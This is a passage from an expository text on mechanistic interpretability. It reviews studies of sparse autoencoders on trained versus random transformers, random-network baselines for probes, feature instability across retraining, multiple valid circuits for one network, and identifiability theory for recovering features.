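Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their original weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of them and had a language model label and score 100 features from each. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

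The control scored close to chance, while the random networks scored much more like the trained one, especially at the larger sizes. One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "papers", whether the passage was about abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. Its label referred to "the word 'papers'", which is correct and makes the feature's activity easy to predict. A random network can produce such features because it still gives each word its own pattern of activations.

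Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers contain more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. They conclude that average labelling scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

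Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper proposes a stricter test for neural networks. An analyst repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and computes

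p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

With 100 random networks, a result passes the usual 5 per cent test only if at most four of them match it.

The paper applied this to sentiment probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. This is probably because sentiment depends partly on vocabulary. If "awful" has its own pattern even in a random network, a probe can learn from the labelled reviews that this pattern means "negative", so the network's training contributes little to the probe's success.

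The middle layers of BERT did pass the test for parts of speech. A probe on Pythia's word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) already explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the locations of places. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better in the last few layers. So the trained layers add geographical information, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

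### Features that change when the dictionary is retrained

If a sparse autoencoder finds the network's own features, training it again from different random starting weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this on a small Pythia model in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

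Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30 per cent with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

The matching rule was fairly generous. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions would match either one. In the water-tank example, the rotated latent that was half level and half brightness would have counted as "water level". Two "shared" features therefore need not mean exactly the same thing, although the matches are not chance, since random directions with hundreds of components almost never come that close.

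Some features without a match still have good labels. One was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. So even when a feature has a good label, the next training run may not find it again.

#### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the seventh layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it was in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it was in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. (These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.)

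Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases and meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 11 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent of labels for unstable features.

The unstable features also lay in roughly the same part of the activation space in every run, though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They made 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in a plane can be rewritten as many other sets of directions, so the data determine the plane but not the features in it.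 Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in real models has this cause.

The type of dictionary matters as well:

| Type of dictionary | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
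| ReLU (a penalty on total strength) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

The ReLU dictionary is by far the most reproducible, but it describes the activations least accurately. Similarly, the penalties on hybrid models selected a single stiffness for the spring, but not necessarily the correct one. Reproducibility shows that the data and the training method together lead to one answer, and a stricter method can produce that consistency by itself.

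Feature stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which high scores for automatic labels do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic labels could still score highly.

#### More data

Longer training makes features more stable, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell to about 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens and levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough for a reconstruction nearly as good as the full dictionary's, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched those in the full dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. A researcher who watched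 only the reconstruction error would therefore stop training long before the features had settled. Labelling scores showed no consistent trend and were sometimes higher with less data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow without limit, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it. They assume, among other things, identifiability, meaning that the best possible dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. The retraining experiments give reason to doubt this assumption for at least some features.

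### Many circuits for one network

To explain how features combine into a computation, some researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then say what each unit in it does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check every possibility. Its main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

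They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, a unit whose activation is the sum of its two inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it can be an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on whether the boundary between "off" and "on" is set at 0.5 or 1.5. The interpretations have to fit together from layer to layer, which removes many combinations but leaves about 45,500 across the 85 circuits.

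Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that implement it. They tested for this with interventions, replacing a unit's activation with its value for another input and checking that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tried two different algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

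As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, which must also use the same units for many tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

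### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such failures share a root cause, non-identifiability. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that an analyst estimates from a network's activity, and asks the analyst to state three things: which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure the errors. The best explanation e minimises the average error

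L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. If several explanations reach the minimum, the analyst should report all of them.

In the paper's smallest example, the choice of test determines whether there is a unique answer. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If an analyst switches off everything outside a proposed circuit and checks the output, three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if the analyst sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real output becomes 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both.

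Testing explanations on more questions can only reduce the number that fit perfectly, which is a good reason to prefer interventions to passive recordings. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and in the XOR network, 159 explanations agreed perfectly with the network even under intervention.

The claim of a single root cause is too strong even by the paper's own account, which distinguishes non-identifiability from ordinary sampling error, explanations that fit badly, and claims about something other than what was measured. The untrained networks mostly illustrate the last of these. The feature for "papers" might reappear in every dictionary and still not be evidence of what the network learned in training. More identifiable features would not fix that problem, but a comparison with random networks reveals it.

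### What a claim about "sentiment" has to specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask for similar commitments in *Position*, using the language of causal inference. They say researchers should state the target quantity, the class of interventions their claim covers, and the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish.

Their three levels of evidence come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a sentiment feature, they look like this:

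| Level | Question | Example of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the feature vary with sentiment? | A probe on layer 12 classifies 92 per cent of new reviews correctly | Sentiment can be read from layer 12 |
| Intervention | Does editing the feature change the output? | Adding the direction makes the model's text more positive, on average | This edit changes the tone on prompts like those tested |
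| Counterfactual | Would this particular output have been different? | A rerun of the same case, with a justified account of what stays fixed | The feature made the difference in this case |

(The 92 per cent figure is from an invented example of theirs.) Success at one level doesn't establish success at the next. A probe may find information that the network never uses. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues in which a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task. A successful edit also doesn't show that the direction contains only sentiment. If cheerful reviews in the training data are also less formal, the same direction may make the text both happier and more casual. The direction would then be useful for controlling tone, but "sentiment" would be too narrow a name for it.

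The third level is easier to reach for activations than for concepts. A researcher can rerun a network on the same text with the same random seed, change one activation, and see exactly what the network would have produced. To see what it would have produced if it had represented a review as positive, she must already know which activations represent a review as positive, which is what naming the feature was supposed to establish.

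Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field, so the figure measures loose wording more than false results.

### When theory says the features are recoverable

Unsupervised learning can't in general recover latents through an unrestricted nonlinear decoder, but a language model's training contains an anchor of sorts. It has to predict the next token, and the training loss (cross-entropy) rewards it for assigning the right probabilities. In the usual design, the last layer's activations a(x) for a text x give each possible next token y a score w_y · a(x), and these scores determine the probabilities. For any two tokens y and y₀,

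log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (w_y − w_y₀) · a(x)

Suppose a second model with activations ã(x) gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Then the left-hand side is the same for both. If there are as many independent differences w_y − w_y₀ as there are activations, we can solve for a(x) and get

a(x) = A ã(x)

for one fixed matrix A. It is the same subtraction as in the theorem for auxiliary variables, with the next token in place of the month. A vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens should easily supply 768 independent differences.

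*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond relating two models to each other and relates a model to the world. It assumes that an invertible function generates the data from a set of latent variables, that all of these latents matter for the classification task, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Under these assumptions, the network's representation is a linear function of the true latents. That function can still mix latents such as sentiment, topic and formality. If only a few latents are active at once, sparse coding can then separate them, leaving only their order unknown.

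As evidence for the linear step, they added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and got roughly its activations for a picture of both. In this small test, which used only pictures, the pattern held across ten examples but did not hold for the raw pixels.

Language fits the assumptions less well. The words "thanks a lot" can be grateful or sarcastic, so the function from latents to text isn't invertible. No real training run reaches the best possible solution, and two trained models never agree exactly on every probability. The subtraction argument also covers only the last layer, but researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on middle layers. Paulo and Belrose mention research suggesting that some features are not linear. The assumption that every latent matters to the task is more plausible for sentiment, since the tone of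 a review affects which words come next. Sparsity is plausible too, because any one sentence leaves out most subjects.

The retraining experiments test the second step indirectly. If sparse coding recovered the true latents up to order, every run would return the same dictionary. For GPT-2, about half of the dictionary recurs in almost every run. This is much more than the general impossibility result would suggest, but well short of the full agreement that the theory implies.

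*Sparse shift autoencoders*, which Joshi and colleagues describe from earlier work, rely instead on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, much as pairs of tank photographs revealed which quantity had changed. If the pairs are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. For example, if some pairs differ only in sentiment, some only in topic, and some in both, the two concepts get separate latents. But if every change from praise to complaint comes with a change from films to restaurants, the method can't separate them.

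A researcher can partly check this by looking at the pairs. But rewriting "the soup was excellent" as "the soup was awful" changes more than sentiment, since "awful" is also stronger and less formal than, say, "disappointing". If every negative version in the data is blunter than its positive partner, the recovered feature will combine negativity with bluntness.

### The pragmatic reply

Many researchers would answer that they do not need a feature's name to be true. Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that several incompatible explanations do no harm if each one predicts or controls the model's behaviour well enough. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability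 methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks.

For some purposes this is a complete answer. If a company adds a direction to its chatbot's activations to make replies friendlier, and readers find the replies friendlier, the company has tested what it cares about, whatever the direction is called.

But the reply leaves no reason to expect the direction to work on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues note that many internal explanations may pass a practical test and then fail elsewhere, and they cite a study in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed. The chatbot company would have to test the direction again on complaints, in other languages and after every update to the model. If it had correctly identified a sentiment variable, it could predict some of those results.

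It also means giving up conclusions based on a feature's absence. A feature can be useful without being unique or part of a complete list, but showing that a feature is absent requires a complete list. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that researchers might "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might allow them to verify that the model will never lie. Suppose an auditor searches one dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none. Another dictionary might still contain one, since in the nine-run experiment about a third of the features in each dictionary were missing from all the others.

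### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

In some ways, a neural network is much easier to study than a spring. The observer of the spring had only a film of its position and no measurement of its mass, whereas a researcher can measure every quantity inside a network and record every activation without noise. She can also change any activation, rerun the same input as often as she likes, and build a random network for comparison. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, few other sciences have such access.

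A sentiment feature is harder to check than a fitted mass because sentiment has no agreed unit or measuring instrument. An engineer can check the mass by weighing the block, and any good scale will give the same number of kilograms. Researchers compare a sentiment feature with star ratings or the judgements of paid annotators, which can differ. One reviewer may mean "not bad" as praise and another as a complaint. If the feature doesn't match the ratings, either may be wrong, or they may measure different things that people call sentiment.

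This limits which of the four strengths of claim a researcher can support. She can support a tracking claim by showing that the feature rises with the ratings on new texts, provided she names the rating procedure. A scaled claim also requires equal steps in the feature to be equal steps in sentiment, and nobody has established that the step from one star to two equals the step from four to five. A claim in units cannot be supported until people agree on a unit. An interventional claim, which is often the hardest to test in a river basin, is the easiest to test here, as long as it concerns the effect of an edit on the model's output.

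McDermott's renaming test also gives a different result. A physicist could recover the names of m and k from their places in the equation of motion. The equations of a sparse autoencoder treat all 16,384 features alike, so if somebody deletes the labels, the form of the equations doesn't show which feature was "sentiment". To restore the name, a researcher has to look at which texts activate the feature and what happens when she edits it, and both depend on the texts she chose to try.
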